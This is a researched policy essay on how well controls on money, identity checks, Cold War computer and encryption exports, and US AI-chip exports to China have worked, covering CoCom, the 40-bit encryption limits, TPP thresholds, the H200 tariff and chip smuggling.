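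American financial firms filed about 4.6 million suspicious activity reports in the 2023 fiscal year, and some 20 million routine reports of large cash transactions. So many reports may help little, because most of the people flagged as suspicious may be innocent. Suppose a bank has a million customers, of whom 1,000 launder money, and its checks flag 90 percent of the launderers and 5 percent of everyone else. It reports 900 launderers and 49,950 innocent people, so fewer than 2 in 100 reports concern a launderer. At a company with 1,000 customers and one launderer, the same check would produce about 50 false alarms, few enough to investigate one by one.

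In the best-known estimate of what the system achieves, the researcher Ronald Pol calculates in *Anti-money laundering* that authorities intercept about $3 billion a year out of an estimated $3 trillion in criminal funds, or 0.1 percent. Compliance costs banks and other businesses more than $300 billion, over a hundred times what authorities intercept. A 2011 UN study put the success rate at 0.2 percent, according to interest.co.nz.

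Nobody can observe criminal income directly, and Pol acknowledges that the data are poor. But the conclusion would hold even if the estimates were far off, because if criminals earned only $1 trillion, the authorities would still be intercepting just 0.3 percent of it.

A more serious objection is that recovered money may be the wrong measure. Controls could deter some crime by making laundering slower and more expensive, even if no money is seized. They may also help the police convict people whose money can no longer be recovered. Ferwerda (2018), in *The Effectiveness of Anti-Money Laundering Policy*, found that European officials disagreed about the goal, with answers ranging from fighting drug crime or tax evasion to complying with FATF's own rules. Convictions are no better as a measure, as IFC Review's *A Look at 20 Years of Anti-Money Laundering* points out, because a high number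 could mean good policing or a lot of laundering. Pol's figures therefore show that the system recovers very little for its cost, but not how much crime there would be without it.

*The least effective policy*, from the Florence School of Banking and Finance, says regulators punish firms for breaking procedures because they cannot measure money laundering. A bank that fears a fine has reason to report too much and to drop customers whose business is worth less than the risk. In 2013 Barclays moved, without an order from any official, to close the accounts of many money-transfer companies in Britain. One was Dahabshiil, the largest serving Somalia, where many families live on money from relatives abroad. Dahabshiil won a temporary court order against the closure and later settled.

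### What makes an identity check work

Identity checks work better where there are few sellers. Cheating is profitable if the gain exceeds the fine multiplied by the chance of being caught. In a country with 100,000 SIM vendors, an inspector who can visit 100 a year reaches 1 in 1,000 of them, so only a fine of more than $1,000 will deter a vendor who earns an extra dollar on a falsely registered card. If the sellers were 100 large companies, the same inspector could visit them all.

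Identity checks work better for large transactions, which can justify the cost of a careful check. Spending $50 on an investigation is trivial for a $5 million loan but makes no sense for a $5 SIM card. Stand-ins are also harder to find for large purchases, since a student can plausibly buy a phone card but not a shipload of machinery. But buyers can split one large purchase into many small ones, as people do with cash deposits to stay below the American reporting threshold of $10,000.

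A seller that keeps dealing with a customer can correct a mistake in the first identity check. A bank sees every payment through an account, so it can notice that a customer registered as a bakery never buys flour, and it can freeze the account. A shop that sells something outright can do neither. A cloud company that rents out chips is closer to the bank.

| | Prepaid SIM card | Monthly phone contract | Bank account |
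|---|---|---|---|
| Who checks | Many small vendors | The operator | The bank |
| Value of each customer | Often a few dollars | A regular monthly payment | Often thousands of dollars |
| What the company learns later | Little about who is paying | Whether the named customer pays | Every payment in and out |
| Common disguise | A card in another person's name | A stolen identity | A borrowed account or a shell company |

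The effects of these rules also depend on the quality of identity documents. An operator that can check a customer's details against a reliable state database will catch more false names, but people missing from that database will lose service.

Pol estimates that criminals keep nearly all their money even though banks have these advantages. A bank may know who opened an account but not whose money is in it, because a company can have a lawful director and genuine papers but a hidden owner.

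## Export controls on computers and encryption before AI

Throughout the Cold War, Western governments wanted to keep powerful computers from the Soviet military while letting their companies sell less powerful ones to Soviet civilians, so they also had to worry about what buyers did after a sale. They relied on export controls, which are rules that bar an item from going to certain places, users or uses without a government licence.

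### How one member could block a sale

The Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom) grew out of an agreement in November 1949 and lasted until 1994. Its members were the United States, most of its NATO allies and Japan. It was not based on a treaty, and the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment (1979), in *Multilateral Export Control Policy*, doubted that the members had ever written their agreement down. Secrecy suited governments that would have had trouble defending the embargo at home.

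CoCom kept three lists, covering weapons, nuclear materials, and industrial goods with possible military uses, such as jet engines and computers. Most of the arguments concerned the industrial list, which banned some items, allowed others in limited quantities, and allowed the rest if the exporting government monitored their use. The number of banned items rose from 86 in November 1949 to 285 in January 1952, during the Korean War, then fell to 118 by July 1958 and later settled at around 150.

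A company that wanted to sell a banned item asked its own government for an exception, and the government put the request to the other members at a weekly meeting, where any one of them could block the sale. In 1977 members considered 1,087 requests and rejected 31. The United States objected to 30 of those 31, but it had also made 419 of the requests, probably because American companies led the world in computers.

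CoCom may have stopped more sales than its low rejection rate suggests. Governments often settled difficult cases privately instead of bringing them to the committee, and some companies presumably never applied. A government that lost the vote could still go ahead by claiming a national interest, though members had done so only about a dozen times in 30 years.

A member could also do harm by answering slowly. CoCom expected a decision within 18 days, but American officials often took much longer because several departments reviewed each case. Some foreign officials and businessmen suspected the United States of holding up their sales to help its own companies. American merchants had accused Britain's cable censors of much the same thing during the First World War.

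In 1978 Japan used CoCom's unanimity rule against a US application to sell an IBM computer to a factory in Shenyang, China. Japan objected that IBM's Japanese subsidiary had assembled the machine from parts made outside the United States, so the application should come from Japan. Gong (2025) recounts in *Computers for China* that the Americans withdrew their request, Japan submitted its own, and CoCom approved it. The dispute was about which country should license the sale, not whether China should have the computer.

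### Selling a computer and visiting it every month

CoCom began to control computers in 1958. By the 1970s its limits were based on the processing data rate, roughly the number of bits a machine could handle per second. In 1974 President Nixon approved a policy of raising the limit for simplified approval from 8 million bits per second to 32 million. Gus Weiss, who ran the study behind the decision, explains in the CIA's *The Farewell Dossier* that détente implied more trade with the Soviet bloc and so needed more liberal rules.

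The text of the decision is in CIA's *Soviet Clandestine Collection of Embargoed Technology* (1976). CoCom would automatically approve a computer below the limit 28 days after receiving the application, on three conditions:

- The exporting government had to vouch for the buyer and the intended use.
- The buyer had to sign a statement promising peaceful use, access to the computer room and a report of any significant change.
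- The seller had to visit the computer every month, or every quarter for smaller machines, and report on its use.

More powerful machines would still need individual review, and the means to design and manufacture computers remained restricted.

Buyers did not always accept these conditions. In 1974 the French subsidiary of the American company Control Data agreed to sell China a powerful computer, the Cyber 172, for processing data from offshore oil surveys. China refused on-site inspections, and the United States held up the French request at CoCom. According to Gong, the compromise was to have a Control Data technician on site for 18 months, without unrestricted access to the machine. The Americans withdrew their objection in October 1976, and the computer was delivered in September 1979. The technician was there to provide a service but could also have noticed how the computer was used.

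In January 1985 CoCom introduced more complicated limits, according to *Commerce Dept. Will Strengthen Monitoring of Computer Exports* (Mann, 1985). Governments could license computers of 5 to 15 million bits per second on their own, as long as they reported the sales every month. Machines between 28 and 48 million needed a 30-day review, and any member could veto the sale of a machine above 48 million. American officials disagreed about whether one objection could also stop a sale in the 28-to-48 million range. They also worried about the exemption for "embedded" computers, those built into other products, because on one reading of the definition no existing product qualified.

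### A threshold that doubled every 15 months

By the 1990s American rules measured computers in MTOPS, millions of theoretical operations per second. In 1992 the Commerce Department defined a supercomputer, which needed an export licence, as a machine of 195 MTOPS or more. A rule in the Federal Register (1994) raised the threshold to 1,500 that February. The United States had wanted 2,000 in its separate supercomputer agreement with Japan, but Japan, protesting that Washington had decided alone, refused to go above 1,500.

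From 1996 the United States sorted countries into four tiers for computer exports. The third tier, which included Russia, China, India and Pakistan, was for countries where officials saw a risk that buyers would divert computers to weapons work. The table gives the most powerful computer that a civilian buyer in these countries could get without a licence. *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006) traces how this limit rose.

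| Date of rule or announcement | Limit in MTOPS |
|---|---|
| January 1996 | 7,000 |
| July 1999 | 12,300 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 |

The limit rose 27-fold in six years, doubling about every 15 months, as officials tried to keep up with ordinary products. One Intel Itanium processor ran at about 6,500 MTOPS, and a popular server with 32 processors reached 190,000, the limit chosen in 2002. By 2004, new desktop computers ran at 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS, at least 30 times the speed of a 1992 "supercomputer", so exporting them would have required a license under the 1992 threshold.

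A buyer could also link several smaller machines together. Ten 7,000-MTOPS computers had a combined speed of up to 70,000 MTOPS, though none needed a licence on its own. A US House committee reported in 1999 that Chinese buyers were doing this. Linked machines lose some speed passing data to each other, but that matters little for work that can be split into independent parts.

The National Academies' *Finding Common Ground* (1991) called fixed thresholds for supercomputers obsolete and proposed thresholds that would change with the technology. Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart found in *Building on the Basics* (1995) that governments could not effectively control the export of some computers. They recommended thresholds that reflected both this limit and the computing needs of important military applications. A threshold cannot stop a weapons designer who needs only a computer that anyone can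 buy.

In 2006 the United States replaced MTOPS with a measure that counted only certain high-precision calculations. According to the Federal Register's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006), MTOPS was hard to calculate and ranked computers badly. The notice also cited the growth of clusters built from ordinary parts. Today's AI chip rules use another measure, total processing performance.

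Inspectors had trouble tracking computers after they were sold. Russia obtained 16 IBM computers without the required licences and installed them at the nuclear weapons laboratory at Sarov. After two years of negotiations, it moved them to a commercial computing center in the same town. In 1997 Congress ordered checks on every computer above 2,000 MTOPS sold to a third-tier country. By January 2002 about 700 inspections were overdue, some for machines no longer advanced enough to control. China had refused access to some of the more advanced machines.

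### Smuggling and false papers

The Soviet Union began organising the theft of Western technology on a large scale in 1963, when the KGB set up a department for it. By the early 1980s about 1,000 officers were working on this abroad, according to Lind and Mastanduno in *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025). They bribed customs officials, placed agents in companies and set up dummy firms.

In the best-known breach of CoCom controls, Toshiba Machine of Japan and Kongsberg, a Norwegian state-owned firm, sold the Soviet Union computer-controlled milling machines in the early 1980s. A Leningrad shipyard used them to make quieter submarine propellers. The sale needed little disguise. Galeev and Sastry report in *The Cold War History of Export Controls* that Norway's trade ministry listed the Norwegian part of the order as spare parts for a civilian plant, and that Japan's registered the machines as older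 models that CoCom did not control. The suppliers kept adjusting the software on site until 1984.

Toshiba had turned the Soviet buyers down at first, but it changed its mind after learning that French firms were selling them similar equipment. The French government defended those sales as only "slightly above" the limits. American analysts uncovered the Toshiba sale in 1987, and the United States imposed sanctions on both suppliers. Galeev and Sastry think the punishment was so harsh partly because Americans also feared losing to Japan's technology companies.

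The allies had quarrelled even more seriously a few years earlier. After Poland declared martial law in 1981, the United States banned its companies from helping to build a Soviet gas pipeline to Europe, and extended the ban to European firms that used American technology. European governments told their companies to ignore the ban and honour their contracts. The United States was using export controls to punish the Soviet Union for its conduct in Poland, a purpose its allies had never accepted for CoCom.

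### The fibre-optic line across the Soviet Union

In 1990 the United States refused to let the American telephone company US West and its foreign partners lay a fibre-optic line across the Soviet Union to link Europe with Japan. In October 1991, under American pressure, CoCom still banned exports of fibre cable to the Soviet Union, even though the country needed a modern telephone system to open up its economy.

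Some people suspected that the United States wanted to keep listening to Soviet calls. Press reports in 1991 pointed out that much Soviet long-distance traffic travelled by microwave radio, which American satellites and listening posts could pick up, while tapping a fibre requires physical access. By blocking the fibre line, the United States kept calls on routes it could monitor, much as Britain had pushed German messages onto routes where it could read them by cutting cables in 1914.

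The motive is plausible, but the evidence is circumstantial. It shows that the refusal helped American eavesdroppers, but not that officials refused for that reason. A high-capacity network would also have helped Soviet commanders, which was an ordinary ground for a CoCom ban. The two motives are hard to separate, since part of the network's military value to the Soviet Union would have been that Americans couldn't listen to it. Internal papers from the agencies that reviewed the project would be the best evidence of why officials refused.

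### How much CoCom slowed the Soviet Union

Most writers think CoCom had some effect but that problems within the Soviet economy did more to hold it back. The economist Philip Hanson, whose 1981 book Lind and Mastanduno call authoritative, concluded that the embargo was "probably" an important constraint on Soviet military development. Maurice Mountain, a former director of export controls at the Pentagon, estimated in 1978 that controls on electronics had contributed to an American lead of two to five years. The Defense Department later calculated that Soviet theft and purchases had cut the American lead in microelectronics from 10–12 years in the mid-1970s to 4–6 years in the mid-1980s. The two estimates conflict, and both came from people with reasons to defend controls or ask for stricter ones.

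The Soviet Union often wasted the Western technology it obtained. Factory managers had quotas to meet and little reason to risk disrupting production by adopting it. According to Galeev and Sastry, a truck factory, the state tourism company and the Soviet Olympic Committee all pursued the same model of IBM computer through different channels. By the time Soviet engineers had copied a Western machine, Western companies had usually moved on to newer ones.

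In 1967 the Soviet government shifted money from its own computer research to copying Western machines, within months of an American decision to let Eastern Europe license production of low-performance computers. Cappiello (2010) argues in *Minding the Gap* that the two decisions were connected, and that the Soviet Union made itself dependent on its rival. If so, the West's looser controls discouraged the Soviet Union from developing its own computers, which is partly why it fell behind. But the timing is weak evidence, because Soviet planners had other reasons to save money on research.

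*Cold War Insights for Evidence-Driven Tech Competition Today*, from the American Foreign Service Association, cites how hard Moscow lobbied against CoCom as the strongest indirect evidence that its export controls worked. The lobbying suggests that the controls hurt the Soviet Union, but it cannot show how much they slowed Soviet technology.

### Why Lind and Mastanduno think China is harder

Lind and Mastanduno argue that controls on China face all of CoCom's problems under worse conditions. The Soviet Union directly threatened most CoCom members, but China does not directly threaten the Netherlands or Germany. The Soviet bloc accounted for at most 10 percent of CoCom members' total trade, whereas China is the largest trading partner of Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan and can retaliate by withholding critical minerals. CoCom's decisions applied to all members at once, but Washington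 now negotiates with each government separately, which gives Chinese companies time to stockpile. Chinese companies are also much better than Soviet ones were at using the technology they obtain.

They also expect today's controls to keep growing, as they say CoCom's did. The Office of Technology Assessment's counts only partly support this. The list of banned items shrank by more than half between 1952 and 1958, then stayed fairly stable for two decades. The controls did widen in the late 1970s and 1980s, when American officials began to target manufacturing know-how as well as finished products. It may be safer to conclude that controls grow in a crisis and that allies who want to trade can get them loosened.

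China would probably have innovated even better without the controls, so its progress does not prove that they achieve nothing. But it does mean the United States can count less on China to waste the technology that gets through.

### Encryption as a weapon

The United States also tried to control encryption software, which scrambles messages so that only someone with a secret number, called a key, can read them. Until 1996 strong encryption was on the same list as tanks and missiles, and exporting it required an arms licence.

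In 1992 the US government agreed to quickly approve exports of mass-market programs with keys of up to 40 bits. Netscape published its web browser in two versions, with 128-bit keys for Americans and 40-bit keys for foreigners. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values, and each extra bit doubles the number. In January 1997 Ian Goldberg, a graduate student at Berkeley, found a 40-bit key by trial and error in three and a half hours, using about 250 workstations. At that speed a 56-bit key could have taken 26 years, and a 128-bit key far longer than the age of the universe.

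People outside the United States could write strong encryption without American permission. In Australia, Eric Young wrote SSLeay, a free program that protected web connections at full strength. PGP, a free American program for encrypting email, spread abroad soon after its release in 1991. Prosecutors investigated its creator, Phil Zimmermann, for three years and then dropped the case. An opinion article, CEPA's *H200 A Perspective on Export Control Failures*, argues that American software makers were losing ground to foreign ones until the controls ended. They recovered afterwards, but the internet boom would have helped them anyway.

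Since 1949, American control lists had been "virtually immune from judicial review", in the words of the National Academies. Daniel Bernstein got around this by arguing that the text of a program is speech. He had written a cipher as a graduate student at Berkeley, and the State Department said that publishing it would require an arms licence. In 1995 he sued, claiming that the requirement was censorship. A federal judge agreed, and so did an appeals panel in May 1999, by two votes to one. The appeals court then withdrew the panel's ruling so that a larger group of judges could hear the case. The government rewrote its rules before they did, so the lawsuit left no binding appeals ruling.

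The government relaxed the controls in stages:

- In late 1996 it moved commercial encryption from the arms list to the Commerce Department. Companies could export 56-bit products for two years if they promised to develop a way for the authorities to recover keys.
- In 1998 it dropped that condition for 56-bit products and allowed stronger ones for banks and some other customers.
- In January 2000 it allowed products with keys of any length to go to most countries after a single review, and let people publish source code online if they notified the government.

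Bernstein's case added to pressure from industry lobbying and foreign competition, so it is hard to say how much of the change the case caused.

### Export-grade ciphers in 2015

Long after the export limits ended, many web servers still supported the weak "export-grade" options that programmers had added in the 1990s. Two attacks published in 2015 exploited this. In the first, FREAK, an attacker between a browser and a website changed the browser's opening message to request export-grade encryption. The server replied with a weak 512-bit key, and a bug made some browsers accept it even though they had not requested it. The attacker could then break the key in hours with about $100 of rented computing power. OpenSSL, a descendant of Young's SSLeay, had the bug.

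The second attack, Logjam, exploited a flaw in the protocol itself, so it worked even on browsers without that bug. Most vulnerable servers used the same 512-bit prime number. After about a week of calculations on that number, an attacker could break each connection in about a minute.

The export limit had been meant to weaken foreigners' encryption, but by 2015 it also endangered Americans, who visited the same websites.

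### Why machines were easier to control than code

Cold War mainframes were large and expensive, and only a few companies made them. Their owners needed spare parts, engineers and software updates for years, which gave the seller a reason to visit and the government a way to put pressure on the buyer. But anyone can copy a cipher for almost nothing and use it without contacting its author, and a competent programmer can write their own version from a published description. People exported the encryption program PGP legally as a printed book, which volunteers abroad scanned back into a computer.

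The 40-bit limit affected people who used the encryption built into their browser, because a few American companies wrote most browsers. It did much less to stop a government or criminal who was willing to install something else. The limit probably worked for several years as a way to read as much ordinary traffic as possible, but it largely failed as a way to keep strong encryption from dangerous people.

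Hardware also became harder to control as it got cheaper. The National Academies' *Dual-Use Technologies and Export Control in the Post-Cold War Era* (1994) noted that leading-edge computing reached the mainstream within a few years. In the 1980s the Pentagon insisted on controlling personal computers that, as the *Economist* put it, "could be bought by anybody at a thousand different places". Desktop computers had become almost as hard to control as programs, because buyers no longer needed the manufacturer and could get a replacement anywhere.

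## Export controls on AI chips since 2022

Desktop computers became too common to control, but AI chips brought back the conditions of the mainframe era. A few companies design the best ones, TSMC in Taiwan makes most of them, and a cluster large enough to train a leading model costs billions of dollars. In October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs US export controls, began requiring a licence to send the most powerful AI chips to China.

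### How an American rule reaches a chip made in Taiwan

An Nvidia chip made in Taiwan can travel to a data center in Malaysia without entering the United States. To control such a chip, BIS relies on the foreign direct product rule, which treats certain foreign-made goods as if they were American exports. The version for AI chips has three tests. The chip must be powerful enough to be on the control list. It must be the direct product of listed American technology or software, or come from a factory whose essential equipment is such a product. And it must be going to a destination the rule covers.

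Nearly every advanced chip factory uses American equipment, so the second test covers almost all advanced chips. In January 2025 BIS widened the third test to cover every country, and it kept that scope in November 2026 (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). A shipment that passes all three tests falls under BIS's authority but does not necessarily need a licence. BIS can then impose a licence requirement on any country by adding it to a list.

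European governments defied a similar American ban over the Soviet gas pipeline in the 1980s, but the rule has worked better on chipmakers. In 2020 Washington used it to stop TSMC from making chips for the Chinese company Huawei, and TSMC complied because it could not run its factories for long without American machines and software.

An exporter that needs a licence applies to BIS, which consults other departments. The outcome depends heavily on the review policy for the destination. Under a "presumption of denial", BIS refuses unless the applicant can show an unusually good reason, while under "case-by-case review" it starts with no assumption either way.

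### Thresholds, and chips designed to fit under them

The rules measure a chip by its total processing performance (TPP), which is roughly the number of trillions of operations it can perform per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H100 performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its TPP is about 989 × 16, or 15,800.

The October 2022 rule covered chips that had a performance score of at least 4,800 and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. Nvidia's older A100 met both conditions. Nvidia responded by selling China the A800 and H800, which computed as fast as the A100 and H100 but had slower connections to other chips.

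BIS closed that gap a year later with its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), which dropped the connection speed as a condition and added a measure of performance relative to the chip's size. The rule also extended licensing to more countries and to companies headquartered in China, wherever they operated. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* (2023) cites press reports that updates were expected at least once a year. One of the new cut-offs was a TPP of 2,400, and Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, scored 2,368.

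| Nvidia chip | Approximate TPP | Sales to China |
|---|---|---|
| A100 | 5,000 | Licence required from October 2022 |
| H100 | 15,800 | Licence required from October 2022 |
| A800 | 5,000 | No licence until October 2023 |
| H800 | 15,800 | No licence until October 2023 |
| H20 | 2,368 | Blocked in April 2025, allowed again three months later |
| H200 | 15,800 | Case-by-case review from January 2026 |

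In December 2024 BIS added high-bandwidth memory to the controls and issued two more foreign direct product rules. Squire Patton Boggs' *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules* says the aims were to delay China's development of advanced AI and impair its development of a domestic semiconductor industry. *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China* (Becher, 2025) reports that the Trump administration halted H20 exports in April 2025 and reversed the decision three months later.

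### The rule that nobody enforced

The widest version of the controls never went into operation. The Biden administration issued it in its last week, as BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). It required a licence to export advanced chips to almost every country and, for the first time, controlled the weights of the most advanced closed AI models (the numbers a model learns in training). About 18 close allies could import chips freely, while most other countries faced caps, with a standard national cap of 790 million TPP, or about 50,000 H100s. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* (2025) describes the aim as keeping advanced AI from malicious actors while supplying buyers who accepted security conditions.

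Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the AI Diffusion Rule. Chip companies and American allies protested, and that month the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule and would replace it. The rule remained law, unenforced, until BIS rescinded it on 19 November 2026.

That long interval unintentionally left an older requirement in doubt. Since November 2023, BIS had required a licence to sell advanced chips to Chinese-headquartered companies in any country. The Diffusion Rule moved this requirement into its new worldwide licensing provision. When BIS said it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule, exporters could reasonably ask whether the older requirement still applied. Chinese companies with subsidiaries in places such as Malaysia could then buy chips there that they could not import into China.

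BIS answered on 31 May 2026 that the requirement predated the Diffusion Rule and still applied (BIS, 2026). It let "bona fide operators" of data centers go on using the chips they had. Rosenbaum and Levitt (2026) observe in *BIS Publishes Guidance Regarding License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* that BIS did not define the phrase. Nearly three weeks earlier, the Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive branch for Congress, had found that the 2025 announcement was itself a rule and could not formally take effect until Congress received it. The office cannot force BIS to enforce anything, so the finding changed little in practice. An American company that relied on the announcement was in much the same position as Apple when it restored TikTok.

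### Selling the H200

In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers if the US government received 25 percent of the revenue. In January, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second from presumption of denial to case-by-case review. The strongest chip the rule names, AMD's MI325X, has a TPP of about 20,900 by its published specifications, just under the limit.

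The exporter has to certify, among other things, that:

- American customers will not wait longer for any of its advanced chips, and the order will not take factory capacity from chips for the United States.
- Sales of the model to China and Macau will not exceed half of its sales to American customers.
- An independent laboratory in the United States will test samples from each shipment.
- The buyer will screen its own customers so that prohibited parties cannot use the chips remotely.

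BIS expected the change to bring in about 100 more applications a year.

The government collects its share as a tariff. According to Baker McKenzie (2026), a presidential proclamation of the same day put a 25 percent duty on such chips when they are made abroad and shipped through the United States to foreign customers. The easier review applies only to exports from the United States, so chips shipped directly from Taiwan to China still face a presumption of denial. To qualify for the easier review, an H200 for a Chinese buyer therefore has to go to the United States, where the duty is paid and the chip is tested, before it is shipped to China.

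The detour through the United States probably serves a legal purpose. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, and the 2018 export control law forbids fees for licence applications, but neither forbids a tariff on imports. An earlier attempt to collect a share of revenue had no such basis. In August 2025 Nvidia told investors that officials expected 15 percent or more of the revenue from licensed H20 sales, but that the government had published no regulation requiring it. Customs officers charge the tariff on the declared value of the import, which may differ from the price the Chinese customer pays, so the tariff is not exactly a share of revenue.

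Caixin's *英伟达H200重返中国但收入占比不足1% 预计下财年营收增长70%* (2026) reported in August that Nvidia had begun delivering H200 chips to China in very limited numbers, and that they made up less than 1 percent of its revenue. In the next quarter Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of chips, which would have earned the Treasury about $600 million if the declared values matched the prices. On 17 November Colette Kress, the interim chief executive, said that Nvidia was no longer shipping them, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval* (Betz, 2026) reported that the American approval was still in place and that Nvidia had left Chinese data-center sales out of its forecast for the next quarter.

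The case-by-case limit of 21,000 came 39 months after the original threshold of 4,800 and is 4.4 times as high. That is a doubling about every 18 months, close to the 15 months of the computer thresholds from 1996 to 2002. The comparison is loose, because buyers needed no licence for computers below the old limits, while an H200 still needs one. But the pressure behind both increases was similar. Nvidia's Blackwell chips had already replaced the H200's Hopper generation, and officials found it harder to defend a ban on a chip that was no longer the company's best.

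### Five more countries

BIS's November 2026 rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), keeps the existing controls on China and requires a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk that buyers will pass them on. It also restricts overseas data centers that rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies, and gives chip factories fewer ways to clear a suspicious order.

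Companies with American headquarters do not need the licence in the five countries if the exporter files certain reports. A Malaysian cloud company therefore has to wait for a licence from BIS while an American competitor in Malaysia does not. The difference is reasonable in that BIS can punish an American company more easily, but it also steers business in Southeast Asia to American cloud companies. Governments have reason to object, but under the rule, countries that "tolerate evasion" could face import restrictions, new licence requirements or a lower status in the control system.

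BIS issued it as an interim final rule, so it took effect on 19 November, before anyone outside the government could comment. BIS's announcement (BIS 2026) includes an unusual disclaimer that the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. The Treasury secretary had led the trade talks with China in 2025. Commerce was also facing criticism at the time, and in its *TIMELINE* the advocacy group Public Citizen accused the department of mishandling a chip-smuggling scandal.

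### Affiliates for rare earths

The clearest case of the United States trading a control for something else was the Affiliates Rule, which did not concern chips directly. BIS keeps an Entity List of foreign organisations that can receive American technology only under licence. A listed company could get round this by buying through a subsidiary that was not on the list. From 29 September 2025, the Affiliates Rule extended the restrictions to any company at least half owned by listed companies, counting their stakes together. For example, it covered a firm owned 30 percent by one listed company and 25 percent by another.

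Ten days later China announced broad controls on rare earths, the metals used in magnets, motors and chipmaking equipment. Under the new rules, which copied the American method, a foreign manufacturer could need Beijing's permission to export a product if Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1 percent of its value.

Presidents Trump and Xi met in Busan, South Korea, at the end of October. The United States agreed to suspend the Affiliates Rule for a year, and China agreed to suspend the October controls and issue general licences for rare earths, gallium, germanium, antimony and graphite (Squire Patton Boggs, 2025). The Affiliates Rule had lasted six weeks. BIS estimated that suspending it would reduce licence applications by only 245 a year (Federal Register, 2025), though that figure excludes companies that would have dropped a customer rather than apply.

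The suspension was due to end on 9 November 2026, after which the rule would have automatically come back into force. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) extended the suspension to 10 January 2027. On the same day as the BIS extension, China extended its own suspension of export controls on 16 American organisations by two months, according to Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026). The Chinese announcement did not mention rare earths. Both suspensions were extended by two months and now end together, which suggests that the two governments are still negotiating.

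### Bargaining, drift or ordinary statecraft

When BIS announced the 2022 controls, it said that China was using advanced chips to build weapons, speed up military decisions and abuse human rights. Since then the rules have served other purposes. In 2024 BIS said it wanted to hold back China's chip industry. The January 2026 rule is meant to keep exports from delaying American customers' orders. The H200 tariff raises money, and the United States suspended the Affiliates Rule in exchange for access to rare earths. The November 2026 rule adds cyberattacks, "algorithmic theft" and "weaponized disinformation" to the dangers cited to justify the controls.

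Critics call this drift or haggling. A 25 percent duty does not reduce any threat that an H200 in a Chinese data center poses to American soldiers, and if the chip poses no such threat, the government had weak grounds for the ban. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) criticizes both administrations for treating chips as a prize to withhold or trade. It also argues that the reversals leave the Netherlands, Taiwan and Japan unable to plan, which matters because the controls on chipmaking depend on their cooperation.

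Defenders can reply that states have always traded restrictions for concessions, and that a control nobody would ever lift gives its target no reason to change. Iran's banks regained access to SWIFT under a nuclear agreement. The 2018 law also lists both foreign policy and American technological leadership as purposes of export controls, so easing them in exchange for rare earths falls within the law. The wider aim was public from the start. Three weeks before the October 2022 rule, Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, said that the United States had to keep "as large of a lead as possible" in the most important technologies.

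Of these changes, the tariff best fits the definition of mission creep. Raising revenue is not among the purposes of the export control law, and the government now earns money from each sale it approves, which gives it a reason to approve more. Holding back China's chip industry is a broader reason for the controls, but the restrictions are much the same, since the 2022 rule already covered chipmaking equipment. Suspending the Affiliates Rule narrowed a control, so it can hardly be mission creep, although it taught China that threatening to restrict rare earth exports works.

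The system also has few outside checks. Export control rules are exempt from the usual requirement to give notice and take public comments, and an exporter whose application is denied has little chance of winning in court. Congress could rewrite the rules, and companies that want to sell have lobbied successfully, but foreign buyers cannot vote and have little standing. CoCom is the closest historical parallel because its decisions were almost as hard to challenge from outside. But any CoCom member could block an exception for another member, while the US government can now grant exceptions alone.

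### Smuggling and shell companies

Because crates of chips are hard to detect, estimates of smuggling rest on indirect evidence. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, Center for a New American Security, 2025) estimates that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips were smuggled to China in 2024, with a median of 140,000. In July 2025, the *Financial Times* used sales contracts, company filings and interviews to conclude that at least $1 billion of banned Nvidia chips had reached China in three months. This method is likely to produce a minimum, because contracts show only documented deals.

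Prosecutions provide firmer but smaller numbers. In December 2025 the US Justice Department announced that a Houston company and its owner had pleaded guilty in a scheme to export at least $160 million of H100 and H200 chips, some relabelled with the name of a fictitious company. At roughly $32,000 a chip, that is about 5,000 chips, or less than 4 percent of the median estimate for one year. The court cases alone do not show whether the authorities catch only a small part of the trade or the estimate is too high.

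Much of the trade may not have involved smugglers. *The U.S. is closing a loophole* (Tolomia, 2026) cites a Reuters figure that companies acquired hundreds of thousands of chips through the subsidiary gap between May 2025 and May 2026. The figure is uncertain because it comes from one unnamed person in the supply chain. Nvidia said the May guidance changed nothing for it, because the government had already told it by letter that such sales needed a licence. If so, some of the chips may have come from server makers and resellers, who handle Nvidia's products after it has sold them.

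The case of Megaspeed, a data-center company, shows how hard it is to know where chips end up. In *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, Johnson (2026) cites reports of $12 billion in deals between Megaspeed and Nvidia and says that some of the chips may have gone to China. At $40,000 a chip, including its share of the server, $12 billion would buy about 300,000 chips. A lawful buyer of that many chips can send some elsewhere and still have a full data center to show an inspector.

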